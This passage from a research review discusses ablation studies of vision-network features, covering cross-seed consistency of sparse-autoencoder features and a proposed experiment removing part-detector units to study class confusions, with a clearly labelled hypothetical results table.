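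Sharma attributes the small effect of single features to the network's reliance on many features and regions at once. Blurring a region removes all the evidence in it but also produces images unlike those in training, so the region's true importance probably lies between the single-feature and blurring results.

#### Would another autoencoder give the same result?

Autoencoders trained from different random starting weights learn different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested how much this matters for ablation. He trained several autoencoders on the same layer of DINOv2 or of SigLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and text. He paired each feature with the one in another autoencoder whose direction was most similar, removed each in turn, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between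 the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

The share of pairs that passed was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller autoencoder. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs. Similar directions were not enough, because two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of the picture. Li expresses this with an error that compares what the two features add to the layer:

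error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the error is 0.67, above the limit of 0.25. Applying the same limit to this error correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs.

Li's results mean that one autoencoder is a weak basis for a claim about a network's part detectors. They don't show that Sharma's features are unreliable, because Li did not test ConvNeXt or any measure of class confusion. A study of confusion should repeat the ablation with several autoencoders and rely on effects that recur across them.

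### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these ablation studies both removed a chosen set of part detectors and recorded which wrong labels the classifier then gave. An experiment that does both could have five steps.

1. Choose a group of classes and a part that most of them have, such as mammals and legs, and collect pictures in which annotators have outlined the part. PASCAL-Part and PartImageNet both provide such outlines. Leave out pictures with wrong labels or several labelled objects.
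2. Use half of the pictures to find the leg detectors with the earlier test of covering either the legs or an equal area of the flank. The result should hold for several mammals. Keep all the units that pass, not only the best one.
3. Choose three comparison sets of the same size. The first consists of random units and the second of units that are active for only one class. The third consists of group-level units that do not detect parts, such as units for fur or outline, with the same average activation as the leg detectors inside and outside the group.
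4. Set each set of units to zero in turn, without retraining, and run the network on the other half of the pictures.
5. Count how many pictures of each class get the correct label, the label of another mammal or a label outside the group. Record the difference between the horse and cow scores as well, separately for pictures of horses and of cows.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 pictures of mammals that would confirm the predicted effect of removing a shared part.

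| Units removed | Correct | Another mammal | Outside the group | Share of errors outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Random units | 790 | 189 | 21 | 10% |
| Units for one class each | 700 | 270 | 30 | 10% |
| Leg detectors | 750 | 185 | 65 | 26% |

The table doesn't include the matched fur and outline units because all three explanations allow them to behave like the leg detectors. In the final layer, they must behave alike if they have the same activations and readout weights, since the scores depend on nothing else. The comparison is more informative in earlier layers, because units in later layers may use legs more than fur, or the reverse.

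To test whether the clusters come from parts or from other visual features, researchers would also have to remove all the part detectors at once, then separately remove all the other group-level units, and compare how many more images are misclassified as classes outside their group. If parts produce the clusters, removing the part detectors should cause most of the increase.

To test whether the part detectors act through a category feature, researchers could remove them in an earlier layer while holding a later "mammal" feature at its original value. If the errors then stay within the group, the detectors affect confusion mainly through that feature. If errors still fall outside the group, the detectors also affect confusion independently of it.

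ImageNet has too few validation pictures to study confusions between broad groups one class at a time. It has 50 per class, and the ResNet-50 tested by Malashin and colleagues put only 2.3% of pictures in the wrong broad group, or about one picture per class. Researchers would have to combine many classes or use changes in scores, which can be measured on every picture.

### How the result could mislead

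Later units could hide a real effect by compensating for the removed unit, as in the earlier example of a unit that responds to either legs or torsos. The effect of removal also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units in each round of training. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage, while removing units from the layer before it did more. Comparing networks trained with and without dropout would show how much a weak effect is due to training.

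Retraining after the ablation would make the problem worse, because the network could develop new leg detectors, and its recovery would then be weak evidence of what the original network used. Bau and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks recovered their overall accuracy after losing many units, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) proposes recovery training as a next step.

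General damage can produce a false positive, because removing any important units may shift errors on animal pictures toward classes that aren't animals. If a damaged network guessed at random among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 60% of its errors on these pictures would fall outside the animals, far more than in an intact network. A fair control would remove random units until overall accuracy has dropped as much as it did without the leg detectors, and then compare the share of errors outside the animals.

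Setting units to zero can also create combinations of activations that never occur in training, and this probably affects category features more than part detectors. A leg detector is inactive when grass hides the legs, so the later layers were trained on horses without a leg signal. They were probably never trained on a horse with a head, fur and legs but no activity in a "mammal" feature. Zeroing that feature could cause errors because the combination is new, which would exaggerate the importance of category features compared with parts. Researchers could instead replace each unit's activation with its activation from another picture, such as a horse in tall grass for the leg detectors. For a "mammal" feature, there may be no natural replacement that leaves the rest of the horse intact.
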